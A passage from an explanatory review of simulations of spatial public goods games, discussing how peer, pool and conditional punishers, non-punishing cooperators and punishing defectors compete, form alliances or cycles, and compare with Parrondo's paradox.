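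In *Punish, but not too hard*, Helbing and colleagues explain why this can happen quickly. From a random start, peer punishers and non-punishing cooperators first survive together on small islands among the defectors. Inside an island there is nobody to punish, so both earn the same and copy each other at random. Random copying is very slow to eliminate either strategy over a large area, but on a small island one soon replaces the other. Direct protection is therefore probably most important early in the six-class runs, when the classes are still thoroughly mixed.

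A strong class can also protect a weak one by separating it from the defectors. Lee and colleagues observed this with conditional punishers, who doubled both the fine they imposed and the cost they bore in groups where most members contributed. They divided a 200 × 200 lattice into four equal bands of defectors, non-punishing cooperators, punishers with a fixed fine and conditional punishers. At r = 2.5, with a basic fine of 0.5 and a cost of 0.4, the conditional punishers formed a narrow buffer that protected adjacent cooperators and advanced into the defectors' territory.

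The defectors disappeared. Non-punishing cooperators ended with 7.5 percent of the lattice, fixed-fine punishers with 49.5 percent and conditional punishers with 43 percent. The non-punishing cooperators lost more than two thirds of their starting share, but without punishers they could not have survived at this synergy factor.

It is less clear whether the fixed-fine punishers also needed help. When the conditional punishers instead doubled their fine and cost in groups with few contributors, the same starting bands and basic fine led to complete defection. This suggests that the fixed-fine punishers are weak at a fine of 0.5 and that the more effective conditional punishers had kept them alive in the other run. Confirming this would require a run with only fixed-fine punishers and defectors, because the cooperators and the failing conditional punishers could also have affected the result.

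### Whether the support is mutual

Chen and colleagues call the survival of C3 beside C5 an example of cooperation between punishing strategies, but only C3 benefits. C3 depends on C5, while C5 can eliminate the defectors alone and would then fill the whole lattice. With C3 present, C5 ends up with only about half of it. The pair therefore only partly fits what *Emerging solutions from the battle of defensive alliances* (Szolnoki and Chen, 2023) calls a defensive alliance, a group of competing strategies that protects its members from an outside invader.

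Chen and colleagues write in their conclusion that a losing class can delay the defectors' victory until a more successful one has the chance to "wipe out defectors first". In the pictured runs, the delay matters for C3 itself, which has to survive until C5 has eliminated the defectors. C5 does not need the delay, because it also wins without another class to slow the defectors.

The six-class results are consistent with this. The lowest fine at which the mixture eliminates the defectors is 0.42, and C4 and C5 can each already do so alone at that fine. Nothing suggests that the strong classes need the weak ones to win at this fine.

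C3 may still help C5 locally. When a C5 punisher shares a group with one other contributor and three defectors, its average cost at α = 0.42 is 1.26 if the other contributor belongs to C0, 0.88 if it belongs to C3 and 0.63 if it also belongs to C5. If a fourth defector replaces the other contributor, the C5 punisher's cost rises to 1.68 and it receives less from the pool. C3 is therefore a better neighbour for C5 than a defector or a C0 contributor, but not as good as another C5 punisher. Timing how long C5 takes to eliminate the defectors with and without C3 would show whether C3 speeds up the process.

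Weaker cooperators can also slow a stronger one down. In the 2012 model of conditional cooperators, the most cautious type advanced fully against the defectors only after the other types had died out. Szolnoki and Perc attribute this to a temporary advantage that let the less cautious types take ground from the most cautious one. The defectors then eliminated the less cautious types, which allowed the most cautious type to defeat them. C3 might hinder C5 in a similar way, since it punishes less often and gives up less payoff wherever the two classes face defectors together.

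Help from the weak classes to the strong ones is more plausible at the start of the six-class runs. C5 then holds about 8 percent of the lattice, the same share as in its single-class run, but its members are scattered at random instead of grouped in a compact area. A C5 punisher with only defectors in its five groups earns r − 5 − 20α, or −9.9, and is almost certain to copy a neighbour as soon as it compares payoffs. Other contributors nearby raise its payoff and reduce the number of defectors it has to punish. Even weak classes might therefore help C5 survive the first few steps, until it forms its own clusters. C5's victory from a compact area does not rule this out.

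## Whether weak strategies can defeat defectors together

C3 could rely on C5, which eliminates the defectors with or without help. Strategies that each lose to the defectors on their own can still win as a mixture, but only if they stay close together along the boundary with the defectors.

### Sharing the duty to punish

In their 2014 study, Chen and colleagues compared three ways of dividing the work of punishing, at r = 3.6 and α = 1. At these values, defectors beat both contributors who never punish and contributors who always do. All three runs began with the same arrangement on a lattice of 100 × 100 players, with contributors on half of the sites and defectors on the other half. The results were as follows:

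- Contributors who decided at random whether to punish, with a probability of 0.5, eliminated the defectors.
- Punishers and non-punishers who swapped roles after every round also eliminated the defectors.
- Punishers and non-punishers who kept their roles, and changed only by copying a neighbour, lost the whole lattice to the defectors.

In the two winning runs, every contributor switches between punishing and not punishing, although Chen and colleagues sum up their findings on the lattice with the phrase "two weaker strategies are able to form a stronger one". The random switchers amount to a single class that punishes half of the time, and this class is strong at these values. The permanent mixture, which loses, is the only case with two strategies that compete with each other.

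Punishing and non-punishing contributors depend on each other. In a run with random switching at r = 4 and α = 2, Chen and colleagues counted how often each kind of player replaced another. They classed a contributor as a punisher if it had to punish in at least three of its five groups, and as a non-punisher otherwise. Non-punishers made most of the gains against defectors, but could do so only where punishers were present. Punishers could bear the cost of punishing only because others sometimes punished while they did not.

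### Why the permanent mixture breaks up

The payoff rules show how close a non-punisher has to stay to the punishers. Suppose a contributor has advanced one site beyond a straight boundary, so that it has defectors on three sides. The table compares this contributor with the defector beside it, at r = 3.6 and α = 1.

| Advanced contributor | Contributors behind it | Its payoff | Payoff of the defector beside it |
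|---|---|---|---|
| Non-punisher | Punishers | 3.64 | 2.48 |
| Non-punisher | One row of non-punishers, then punishers | 3.64 | 5.48 |
| Non-punisher | Only non-punishers | 3.64 | 6.48 |
| Punisher | Punishers | −4.86 | 2.48 |

Non-punishers lead the advance against defectors. A punisher that advances is likely to switch back, but a non-punisher directly in front of punishers earns more than the defector, so the defector copies it about 91 percent of the time when it compares their payoffs.

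But the sites they win contain no punishers. After they advance one row, punishers fine the defector in only one of its five groups instead of four. The next non-punisher to step forward then earns less than the defector and copies it about 98 percent of the time when it compares the two. With more rows between the front and the punishers, the fines no longer reach the front, and the non-punishers there are effectively playing a game without punishment, which defectors win at this synergy factor. This matches the short-lived advance that Chen and colleagues saw.

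Neutral drift also separates the two strategies, sorting even a thorough mixture of them into single-strategy patches wherever there are no defectors. Defectors can then beat each patch separately, because punishers on their own have nobody to relieve them of the cost of punishing, and non-punishers on their own have nobody to fine the defectors. Pool punishers would instead lose ground to non-punishers where there are no defectors, because they pay even when there is nobody to punish.

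Random switching prevents both kinds of separation. A defector that copies a contributor also copies its readiness to punish, so it may become a punisher in the next round. Drift cannot sort the contributors into patches either, because they all have the same strategy. When contributors alternate between the two roles instead of switching at random, patches can still form, but a patch of non-punishers becomes a patch of punishers one round later.

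### The comparison with Parrondo's paradox

Chen and colleagues compare the success of role-switching with Parrondo's paradox, in which a gambler wins by switching between two losing games. Parrondo and Dinís (2014), in *Brownian motion and gambling*, explain it with two games in which the player bets one euro per turn:

- In game A, the player wins with probability 1/2 − ε, where ε is a small positive number.
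- In game B, the player wins with probability 1/10 − ε if their capital is a multiple of three, and with probability 3/4 − ε otherwise.

At ε = 0.005, the player loses an average of 1 cent per turn in game A and, in the long run, about 0.9 cents in game B. If the player picks a game at random each turn, they gain about 1.6 cents. Some fixed sequences, such as ABBABB, also win.

Game B keeps bringing the capital back to multiples of three, where the odds are bad. A player whose capital is a multiple of three will probably lose a euro and then probably win it back. Parrondo, Harmer and Abbott, in *New paradoxical games based on Brownian ratchets*, calculated that at ε = 0 a player of game B faces the bad odds in 5/13 of turns (about 38 percent). Game A's odds are the same whether or not the capital is a multiple of three. Mixing in game A at random lowers the share to 245/709 (about 35 percent),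 which is enough to make the combination profitable.

Similarly, on the lattice, always punishing and never punishing both lose, while switching between them wins. Parrondo and Dinís also mention a more general explanation for such effects, that alternating between two processes can stabilise a temporary state. The brief advance of non-punishers beside punishers is such a state, and switching roles renews the conditions for the advance before it collapses.

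However, the mechanisms differ. Parrondo's gambler plays one game at a time and needs no other players, whereas a contributor on the lattice who is not punishing benefits from others who punish in the same group at the same time. Chen and colleagues stress that others must take over the duty while a punisher is free of it. A population in which everyone punishes in one round and nobody does in the next would be closer to the gambling games, but this was not one of their three runs.

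Another difference is that swapping roles after every round succeeds on the lattice, whereas a gambler who strictly alternates between games A and B still loses. A calculation from the rules of the games shows that, at ε = 0, this gambler faces the bad odds in exactly 5/13 of the turns in which they play B, the same share as in game B alone. Strict alternation is therefore merely fair at ε = 0 and loses when ε is small and positive.

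Parrondo and colleagues concluded that the paradox requires rules that depend either on the player's capital or on earlier results. One game can then change the conditions in which the player starts the other. The gain comes from this kind of change even in a version for many players, devised by the physicist Raúl Toral. Between turns of game B, randomly chosen players give a euro to someone else. The gifts leave the total capital unchanged, but they make it less common for a player's capital to be a multiple of three, so the players as a group now profit from game B. On the lattice, the gain instead comes from dividing the cost of punishment while keeping punishers near the front.

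Other switching effects also differ in detail from Parrondo's paradox. *A loser in both environments can survive by switching between them* (2026) describes one that involves no chance, whereas Parrondo's gambler wins only on average over many random outcomes. Role-switching's success on the lattice is therefore better described as similar to the paradox than as an instance of it.

### Alliances with punishing defectors

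Permanent strategies can also stay mixed without switching roles if one of them cannot earn enough to survive away from the other. One example is punishing defectors, who contribute nothing but punish other defectors at a cost to themselves. In *Punish, but not too hard*, Helbing and colleagues simulated them together with non-punishing cooperators and ordinary defectors at r = 3.8, with a cost of 0.05 and a fine of 0.6. By the payoff rules, a punishing defector surrounded only by its own kind earns −3.25, because punishing defectors also punish one another, while an ordinary defector among its own kind earns 0. Punishing defectors therefore need cooperators nearby to exploit.

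Cooperators and punishing defectors start badly in a random mixture. Both kinds of defector exploit the cooperators, but punishing lowers the punishing defectors' payoff, so ordinary defectors displace them at first. Some small clusters of cooperators survive and begin to grow. Once enough punishing defectors are near these clusters, the cooperators and punishing defectors spread together at a nearly constant ratio and drive out the ordinary defectors.

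Helbing and colleagues explain why the ratio corrects itself. If only cooperators moved into the newly won territory, punishing defectors would become too rare, and ordinary defectors could exploit the cooperators again. If only punishing defectors moved in, they would have too few cooperators to exploit. The pair can therefore hold new territory only if both strategies enter it.

A higher fine eventually upsets this balance because punishing defectors also fine one another. Their numbers fall until they can no longer contain the ordinary defectors. At a punishment cost of 0.01, ordinary defectors return when the fine exceeds about 2.17. Above about 3.88, punishing defectors disappear, and the lattice looks as it would without punishment. The alliance also needs the cost of punishment to be low. At r = 3.8, punishing defectors have no effect on the final state if the cost is above 0.095.

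The cooperators and the punishing defectors do not need each other equally, however. Because r = 3.8 is above the threshold of 3.74, the cooperators could coexist with ordinary defectors without punishment, so they need the punishing defectors only to eliminate the ordinary ones. The lattice also does not reach full cooperation, because the punishing defectors remain and contribute nothing.

*Mercenary punishment in structured populations* (2021) describes a related pair of strategies on the same kind of lattice, cooperators and punishers who do not contribute but receive income from a tax on all players. The two can coexist stably. The tax makes the exchange between them explicit, whereas Helbing's punishing defectors get their income only from what cooperators contribute to the common pool.

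Helbing and colleagues found a second alliance, between punishing defectors and peer punishers, in their work on moral and double moral standards. It formed at r = 3.5, where non-punishing cooperators cannot survive without help. The fine was 0.12 and the cost 0.005, so punishers lost far less than the players they punished. Non-punishing cooperators, ordinary defectors and both kinds of punisher each started with a quarter of a 100 × 100 lattice.

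After 250 Monte Carlo steps, the non-punishing cooperators had died out and ordinary defectors held most of the lattice. The two punishing strategies survived by staying together. Peer punishers contributed to the pool that the punishing defectors exploited, and the punishing defectors helped fine the ordinary defectors. By 12,000 steps, the ordinary defectors had disappeared, leaving clusters of the two punishing strategies.

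Helbing and colleagues call this partnership "fragile". Punishing defectors die out if either the fine or the cost of punishing rises far enough, because they then lose too much from being fined or from punishing others. The partnership occurs only in a very small range of costs and fines, and elsewhere punishing defectors usually disappear early.

Ordinary defectors do not necessarily benefit when this partnership ends, because in the same model peer punishers take over the lattice by themselves if the fine is high enough. A higher fine can therefore eliminate the peer punishers' ally and also make that ally unnecessary. In the first alliance, by contrast, the non-punishing cooperators cannot eliminate the ordinary defectors at r = 3.8 once their partners have gone.

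### Non-punishers as a shield for punishers

Although the permanent mixture failed in 2014, punishers and non-punishers do not always need to switch roles to defeat defectors. Flores, Fernandes and colleagues (2020), in *Symbiotic behaviour in the Public Goods Game with altruistic punishment*, found conditions in which the two strategies win together, although each loses alone. In their model of peer punishment, each defector loses an amount γ for every punisher in the group, and each punisher loses γ for every defector. Unlike in the model of Chen and colleagues, each player earns a payoff only from the group centred on itself.

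At r = 3.8 and γ = 1.5, random mixtures formed clusters of punishers surrounded by a thin layer of non-punishers. The layer kept most punishers away from defectors, so those punishers avoided the cost of punishing. The clusters grew until they dominated the lattice. *Cooperator-driven and defector-driven punishments* (2019) likewise describes non-punishing cooperators at the edge of punishers' clusters as a "protective film".

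Flores and colleagues explain the growth as a cycle of three moves. The payoffs below follow from their rules at r = 3.8 and γ = 1.5:

1. A non-punisher on a straight edge earns 2.04, and the defector opposite earns 0.76. The defector copies the non-punisher, which creates a new non-punisher in front of the edge.
2. A punisher inside the cluster has no defectors in its group and earns 2.80. A non-punisher on the old edge, next to the new one, earns 2.04 and copies the punisher.
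3. The new non-punisher earns only 0.52. Without punishment, the defector beside it would earn 1.52, but the punisher that has just moved up to the edge reduces this to 0.02. The defector therefore copies the non-punisher, and the cycle can start again.

In the second move, the punishers advance after the non-punishers have. In the permanent mixture of Chen and colleagues, this did not continue for long. The third move works only if γ is above 1, the same threshold at which a fine lets C0 players earn more than the defectors in their group. The punisher on the edge must also withstand the defector. It earns 0.54 in this position, and it earns more than the defector as long as r is above 2.5.

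Flores and colleagues tested the explanation by placing four square clusters among defectors. The clusters containing only non-punishers or only punishers quickly disappeared. The other two contained both strategies, one in a random mixture and one with non-punishers already arranged around the punishers. Both survived and expanded, and they soon looked much alike, so the strategies did not have to start in the right arrangement. But without the lattice, when players met and copied one another at random across the whole population, both strategies quickly died out at γ = 1.2 and the same r.

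Flores and colleagues note that a similar arrangement appeared briefly in the permanent mixture of Chen and colleagues, but was unstable there. The fine may be part of the reason, because Chen and colleagues set it to exactly 1, whereas the shared success found by Flores and colleagues was widespread only when the fine, γ, was above 1. The models' different cost rules and noise levels may also matter. Repeating the 2014 run with permanent roles and a higher fine, α, would show how much the fine matters.

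### Two weak punishing classes

No published simulation appears to test two weak punishing classes, such as C2 and C3, against defectors without a strong class. In 2015, Chen and colleagues paired each of them only with C5. In their six-class runs, at least one strong class was present wherever contributors took over.

The six-class runs at r = 3.5 and fines below 0.40, in which all contributors died out, come closest to such a test. They suggest that every class and the mixture as a whole were weak at those fines. But they are only indirect evidence about C2 and C3 at α = 0.42, because the fines were lower and each class started with a small share of the lattice.

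C2 and C3 would probably lose at α = 0.42 even if they stayed perfectly mixed. On average, they would punish less often than C3 alone, which already loses, so mixing them would not bring punishment closer to the frequency at which C4 wins. The pair might last longer than C2 does alone, but no strong class is present to defeat the defectors in that extra time.

A more promising pair would combine a class that punishes too rarely with one that punishes too often. At high fines, only a narrow range of punishing frequencies succeeds, and two classes on opposite sides of it could each be weak alone but have an average within it. The non-punishers and permanent punishers in the 2014 experiment were such a pair. They averaged 50 percent, the frequency at which random switchers won, but still lost because they separated. A favourable average would therefore help two weak classes only if something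 also kept them together at the front.

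## How surviving defectors select one punishing class

At r = 3.5, C3 survives beside C5 because C5 eliminates the defectors before C3 dies out. If the defectors survive, the punishing classes compete with one another until only one remains alongside the defectors, even if each class could coexist with defectors on its own.

### A single survivor at r = 4.0

Chen and colleagues also ran the six classes together at r = 4.0, where even C0 can coexist with defectors without help from punishers. At a fine of about 0.2, only C3 and the defectors survived, although each of the other classes could coexist with defectors when no other class was present. C3 was the most effective class at this fine, but even alone it could not eliminate the defectors.

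When the fine exceeded 0.25, contributors took over the whole lattice, and several classes were still present when the defectors disappeared, much as at r = 3.5. High fines harmed C3, C4 and C5 when each faced the defectors alone, but these classes could still survive in the mixture.

C3, the class that wins at low fines, punishes 60 percent of the time. Chen and colleagues call this a "mild form of sanctioning", which is true compared with C4 and C5, but C0, C1 and C2 are milder and all died out. The classes' punishing frequencies are spaced 20 percentage points apart, so the best frequency could be somewhat above or below 60 percent.

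### Selection where contributors meet defectors

Without defectors, all classes earn the same payoff, so none tends to spread at the others' expense. Their payoffs differ only near defectors, where their readiness to punish affects both the costs they bear and the fines defectors pay.

Defectors also let one class displace another without direct contact. They take sites from a less effective class and lose sites to a more effective one. The number of defectors may hardly change while one class grows and the other shrinks.

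A punishing class that can coexist with defectors may still lose to another class, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that defectors would settle at 20 percent of the lattice if C3 were the only other class, and at 40 percent if C1 were. Defectors spread when they are below the balance for the class they face, because each has more contributors to exploit, and they lose ground when they are above it. If both classes are present and defectors hold 30 percent, C3 therefore grows and C1 shrinks. C3's growth pushes the defectors towards 20 percent, and C1 keeps shrinking until it is gone. The class that can hold defectors at the lowest share wins. The example ignores the patchiness of a real lattice, where the classes may face different numbers of defectors.

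A class that punishes at an intermediate frequency can be the most effective, because when one member doesn't punish a defector, another may. The figures below, calculated from the rules of the game, compare the classes at α = 0.2.

| Class | Chance that four contributors of this class fine a lone defector | Average cost for one contributor among four defectors |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | 59% | 0.16 |
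| C2 | 87% | 0.32 |
| C3 | 97% | 0.48 |
| C4 | 99.8% | 0.64 |
| C5 | 100% | 0.80 |

C3 fines a lone defector almost as reliably as C5 does, but an isolated C3 contributor pays 40 percent less on average than an isolated C5 contributor. An isolated C1 contributor pays even less, but lone defectors escape C1's fines about two times in five.

These figures do not explain why C3 beats C2 and C4, which also look like reasonable compromises. Neither does the payoff estimate for a step in the boundary. At r = 4.0 and α = 0.2, the estimated average lead over the defector is 1.07 for C2, 1.04 for C3, 1.00 for C4 and 0.96 for C5. The intermediate classes have larger leads than C5, but the differences are small, and the largest lead belongs to C2. Simulations show that C3 wins, but no calculation has yet reproduced this result.

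### Punishers and non-punishers at r = 4.4

Helbing and colleagues observed the same indirect competition between peer punishers and non-punishing cooperators in their work on moral and double moral standards. They set the synergy factor r to 4.4, a value at which non-punishing cooperators can coexist with defectors. They set both the fine and the cost to 0.1, so each punisher took 0.025 from every defector in a group and paid 0.025 for doing so.

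The run began with non-punishing cooperators, ordinary defectors, peer punishers and punishing defectors placed at random on a 100 × 100 lattice, each occupying a quarter of the sites. After 10 Monte Carlo steps, ordinary defectors were the most common strategy. By step 100, the punishing defectors had almost disappeared, and the non-punishing cooperators had become the most common because their clusters earned high payoffs.

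By step 500, however, the two kinds of contributor had separated into clusters. Peer punishers then took over the space that non-punishers lost to defectors. By step 2,000, the non-punishers had died out, and peer punishers made up a large majority of the population, alongside a small number of defectors.

Separation removes the second-order free-riders because non-punishers in their own clusters no longer benefit from the punishers' fines and must compete for territory with a strategy that withstands defectors better. Defectors displace the non-punishers, so the punishers never have to beat the non-punishers directly.

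The payoff rules suggest that punishers gain by being somewhat better than other contributors at clearing out defectors who get into their territory, even though each fine costs them as much as it costs the defector. Punishing makes no difference across a straight boundary, where a punisher's costs equal the fines of the defector opposite, so a contributor leads by 4.68 whether it punishes or not. But a lone defector deep inside a cluster of punishers pays fines of 0.5 in total, while each punisher next to it pays only 0.05. This reduces the defector's lead over these neighbours from 2.36 to 1.91 and raises the chance that it copies one of them when it compares payoffs from about 0.9 percent to 2.1 percent. The advantage is small, but it can add up over thousands of steps.

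Helbing and colleagues found that peer punishers can also displace non-punishers in larger groups, with 9, 13, 21 or 25 players. They expect the effect to vanish when groups are so large that everyone interacts with everyone else, because the two kinds of contributor can then no longer separate.

Indirect competition also makes the final state change abruptly. When Helbing and colleagues raised the fine at r = 3.8 in *Punish, but not too hard*, contributors who punish replaced those who don't at a threshold. Near that threshold, the two do almost equally well against defectors, but even a slight advantage eventually lets one replace the other completely.

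Surviving defectors can favour non-punishing cooperators over punishers. Lee and colleagues simulated a case with r = 4.0 where each act of punishment cost 0.9 and imposed a basic fine of only 0.5. From a random start, defectors and non-punishing cooperators each ended with about half of the lattice. Punishers held less than 1 percent when the conditional punishers doubled their fine and cost in mostly cooperative groups, and none when they doubled them in the other groups. Non-punishers were more effective against defectors because punishment cost too much.

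Surviving defectors do not always leave only one kind of contributor. *Self-organization of punishment in structured populations* (Perc and Szolnoki, 2012) describes conditions in which all three strategies persist in a cycle: peer punishers invade defectors, defectors invade non-punishing cooperators, and non-punishing cooperators invade peer punishers. Because non-punishers can invade punishers directly, the contest between them no longer depends only on how well each resists defectors.

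### Which punishers win under other rules

The advantage of moderate punishment partly depends on its cost. In one run of their 2013 model at r = 3.5, with a fine of 0.58 and a cost of 0.9, Szolnoki and Perc started unconditional punishers and the milder conditional punishers in separate areas surrounded by defectors. The unconditional punishers kept defectors out of their area, but it shrank from the edges and disappeared by step 2,000. The conditional punishers let defectors form narrow cracks in their territory, but these invasions stalled for lack of contributors to exploit. The conditional punishers then spread and coexisted with the defectors.

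At a lower cost of 0.4, conditional punishers survived alongside defectors when fines were lower, but unconditional punishers abruptly replaced the conditional ones at higher fines. Szolnoki and Perc note that in one of the runs won by conditional punishers, unconditional punishers could have coexisted with defectors if the conditional type had been absent. Similarly, the classes that lost to C3 at r = 4.0 could have coexisted with defectors if C3 had been absent.

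*Individual mobility promotes punishment in evolutionary public goods games* (Cong, Zhao and colleagues, 2017) reports a similar dependence on cost among players who could move. Half of the sites on the lattice were empty. A punisher moved away without punishing if its group contained too many defectors, and the five types of punisher differed in how many they tolerated. All five types started together with non-punishing cooperators and defectors. The types that tended to stay and punish did best when punishing cost 0.3 per defector, but a type with intermediate tolerance was the most common when it cost 0.9. At very high synergy factors, the non-punishing cooperators won. The results are averages over 500 runs, so the most common type was not necessarily the only survivor.

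A different way of updating strategies can favour harsher punishment. In *Strict or Graduated Punishment?* (Shimao and Nakamaru, 2013), players could contribute any amount between 0 and 1. Strict punishers imposed the full penalty on anyone below a threshold, while graduated punishers imposed smaller penalties on those who contributed more. Strict punishment led to more cooperation on a lattice, but graduated punishment did better when players met at random.

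In Shimao and Nakamaru's model, players with low payoffs are more likely to die, and the offspring of a randomly chosen neighbour fills the empty site. Harming a neighbour can therefore help a player spread even if it lowers the player's own payoff. It brings no such benefit under the imitation rule of Chen and colleagues. Shimao and Nakamaru also kept strictness the same for all players in this comparison. They measured which kind of punishment produces more cooperation, whereas the six-class runs show which class wins when several compete.

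### How fast the defectors disappear

Whether several classes coexist or one wins depends on how fast the defectors disappear. If C3 eliminates them quickly, it loses its advantage before the other classes die out. If it can only contain them, it keeps its advantage for the whole run.

The same small advantage can leave one punishing class or two, depending on how long defectors survive, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose that two classes start with equal shares and that, while defectors are present, the ratio of the better class to the worse one grows by 0.1 percent per Monte Carlo step. If the defectors disappear after 500 steps, the ratio is about 1.6 to 1, and both classes are still common. If they disappear after 10,000 steps, it is about 22,000 to 1. On a lattice of 600 × 600 sites, the worse class would then hold at most 16 sites and would probably soon die out by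 chance.

Defectors can persist over a range of fines. When Helbing and colleagues raised the fine in runs where peer punishers and defectors coexisted, the clusters changed shape. This changed how many neighbours with the same strategy each player at the boundary had, which partly offset the higher fine. The punishers gained ground but didn't win completely, so defectors survived and continued to separate the more effective strategies from the less effective ones.

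Lee and colleagues' runs at r = 2.5 and a punishment cost of 0.4 fit this explanation. Just above the fine at which defectors lost their dominance, conditional punishers who doubled their fine in mostly cooperative groups rose to about 80 percent of the lattice. At higher fines, their share fell, and punishers with a fixed fine and non-punishing cooperators became more common. Faster removal of the defectors could explain this shift, but a higher fine also changes the payoffs, so the runs do not isolate the effect of time.

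Selection on punishment can depend on defectors even without a lattice. *Darwinian Evolution of Cooperation via Punishment in the "Public Goods" Game* (2010) describes a well-mixed population in which players inherit their probabilities of contributing and punishing. When punishment was effective and reduced the punisher's payoff only slightly, defectors practically vanished, and the probability of punishing began to drift because it no longer affected success.

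Chen and colleagues changed how quickly defectors were removed only by changing the fine. A more direct test would keep the fine fixed and vary how long defectors stay on the lattice. Helbing and colleagues came close to this by letting rare mutations bring defectors back, which greatly accelerated the punishers' victory over non-punishers.

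## When an added punishing strategy helps the defectors

In the model of Chen and colleagues, C5 keeps C3 alive, and the weaker classes do not stop the stronger ones from eliminating the defectors. Under other rules, adding a second kind of contributor can let defectors win where one kind of punisher alone would beat them. The clearest cases come from simulations that add pool punishers, who pay a fixed sum into a punishment fund whether or not anyone defects.

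### What peer and pool punishers pay

In 2011, Szolnoki and colleagues put peer punishers, pool punishers, non-punishing cooperators and defectors on the same square lattice, with the same copying rule and noise as in the model of Chen and colleagues. They set a cost c and a fine f, and tried a "hard" and a "weak" version of peer punishment. The payments in each group are as follows:

| Type of punishment | Each punisher pays | Each defector pays |
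|---|---|---|
| Pool | c | f if the group has at least one pool punisher |
| Peer, hard version | c for each defector | f for each peer punisher |
| Peer, weak version | c/4 for each defector | f/4 for each peer punisher |

In the hard version, a peer punisher gives up more payoff to punish than a pool punisher does when the group has two or more defectors. In the weak version, it gives up less, except in a group with four defectors, where both punishers give up the same amount.

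A pool punisher always earns c less than a non-punishing cooperator in the same group, because both make the same contribution and receive the same share, but the punisher also gives c to the punishment pool. Even in an area without defectors, a pool punisher earns 5c less than a non-punisher over its five groups. Peer punishers have no one to punish there, so they also earn 5c more than pool punishers. At c = 0.1, the difference is 0.5, and a pool punisher that compares itself with either type adopts the other's strategy about 73 percent of the time.

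Pool punishment also hurts defectors less than peer punishment when there are several punishers. *Time-dependent effects hinder cooperation on the public goods game* (2022) compares the two at a fine of 0.125 and a cost of 0.0125. Peer punishment led to more cooperation, because defectors paid a fine to every peer punisher in the group but only one fine to the pool.

### How non-punishers open the way for defectors

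Peer punishers can also lose because of contributors who do not punish at all. Szolnoki and colleagues found this with hard peer punishment at r = 2 and a cost of 0.8. Pool punishers died out at every fine they tested there. The outcome among the other three strategies depended on the fine:

- Below 0.997, defectors invade the peer punishers' territory and win.
- Between 0.997 and 1.48, peer punishers beat defectors in a direct contest, but defectors usually win if non-punishers are present.
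- Between 1.48 and 2.10, all three strategies coexist.
- Above 2.10, peer punishers take over the lattice.

Non-punishers do so much damage because punishers copy them. A peer punisher in the front row of a straight boundary punishes seven times across its five groups, which lowers its payoff by 7c, or 5.6. A non-punisher in the same position avoids this loss, and the punishers on either side copy it almost every time they compare payoffs. Non-punishers therefore spread along the boundary in a layer one player thick.

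The following payoffs, calculated for a straight boundary at a fine of 1.2, show what happens if the layer thickens.

| Contributors nearest the defectors | Payoff of the front contributor | Payoff of the defector opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Peer punishers only | −3.4 | −5.6 |
| One row of non-punishers, then peer punishers | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| Two or more rows of non-punishers | 2.2 | 2.8 |

If a single row of non-punishers separates the defectors from the peer punishers, a defector facing that row still shares a group with one peer punisher and is fined once. If there are two rows, the defector is not fined and earns more than the non-punisher it faces.

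The layer can thicken because non-punishers also spread backwards into the punishers' territory by neutral drift. Szolnoki and colleagues describe the layer as a "cooperator reservoir" that supplies this territory with non-punishers. Defectors break through where enough non-punishers happen to gather near the boundary. Once the peer punishers are gone, the defectors eliminate the non-punishers too.

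A higher fine strengthens the remaining protection. At a fine of 2, the defector facing a single row of non-punishers earns only 0.8. This may be why the three strategies can coexist at higher fines, with peer punishers advancing in some places and defectors in others. When punishing costs less than about 0.59, a sufficiently high fine eliminates the defectors fairly quickly.

Between 0.997 and 1.48, defectors do not win every run. On larger lattices, a colony of peer punishers is more likely to outlive the non-punishers, and a big enough colony can take over. But the descendants of a single non-punisher placed on the colony's boundary can reverse its advance.

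For weak selection, Wang and colleagues derived a similar range of fines in which either defectors or contributors win, depending on the starting mix. At r = 2 and a cost of 0.8, their formulas give a range of about 0.32 to 5.5. The calculation predicts that the winner can depend on the starting mix, but it greatly overestimates the range of fines where this happens and does not predict that the three strategies can coexist.

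A layer of non-punishers can also help punishers. In the model of Flores and colleagues, it shielded them and let them advance. With the synergy factor of 3.8 used there, a non-punisher on a straight edge earns more than the defector opposite, even if nobody fines that defector. In the model of Szolnoki and colleagues, with a synergy factor of r = 2, such a non-punisher earns less than the defector. The two models also calculate payoffs differently, so the synergy factor may not be the only reason for the opposite results.

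### The cycle of pool punishment

Pool punishers lose ground to non-punishing cooperators everywhere, whereas peer punishers do so mainly where there are defectors to punish. The pool punishers' disadvantage can produce a rock-paper-scissors cycle. Szolnoki, Szabó and Perc (2011), in *Phase diagrams for the spatial public goods game with pool-punishment*, simulated pool punishers with only defectors and non-punishing cooperators. Over a wide range of costs and fines, pool punishers invaded defectors, defectors invaded non-punishers, and non-punishers invaded pool punishers. All three strategies survived because each kept gaining ground somewhere on the lattice.

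At r = 2 and a cost of 0.01, pool punishers first coexisted with defectors as the fine rose, and then eliminated them. At still higher fines, defectors returned because the fine reduced their payoffs enough for non-punishers to survive. The non-punishers then displaced pool punishers, and defectors could exploit the non-punishers. In the resulting cycle, the share of pool punishers fell as the fine rose.

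Pool punishers also need a higher fine if punishing costs more. At r = 2 and low noise, each increase of 1 in the cost raises the fine they need against defectors by about 1.25. This is because, under the payoff rules, a pool punisher pays the cost in all five of its groups, whereas a defector on a straight boundary pays the fine in only four.

At r = 3.5 and a cost of 0.4, pool punishers took over at fines somewhat above 0.66. At higher fines, the shares of the three strategies swung more and more widely until one disappeared. Pool punishers won if the non-punishers died out first, but defectors won if the pool punishers did, because the non-punishers could not then survive. The cycle became stable only at fines above about 1.30.

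At fines between about 0.61 and 0.66, a different cycle appeared, in which a stable mixture of defectors and pool punishers acted like a single strategy. This mixture invaded areas of pure defectors, defectors invaded non-punishers, and non-punishers invaded the mixture. Pool punishers can therefore share an area with defectors without losing ground to them.

Wang and colleagues confirmed mathematically that pool punishment can cause a cycle on a network but not in a well-mixed population, where defectors eventually win if r is below the group size. For groups of five under weak selection, the cycle requires a fine above

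(5/2)(1 − r/5 + c).

At r = 2 and c = 0.1, this gives 1.75. In Szolnoki and colleagues' simulations, which use stronger selection, the cycle already exists at a fine of 0.78.

In any such cycle, strengthening one strategy tends to benefit the strategy that invades it. Lee, Cleveland and Szolnoki (2023) found an example in *Supporting punishment via taxation in a structured population*. In their model, all players paid a tax of 0.2 per group, which the punishers in the group shared. Each punisher paid a cost of 1 and imposed a fine of 0.9 on every defector.

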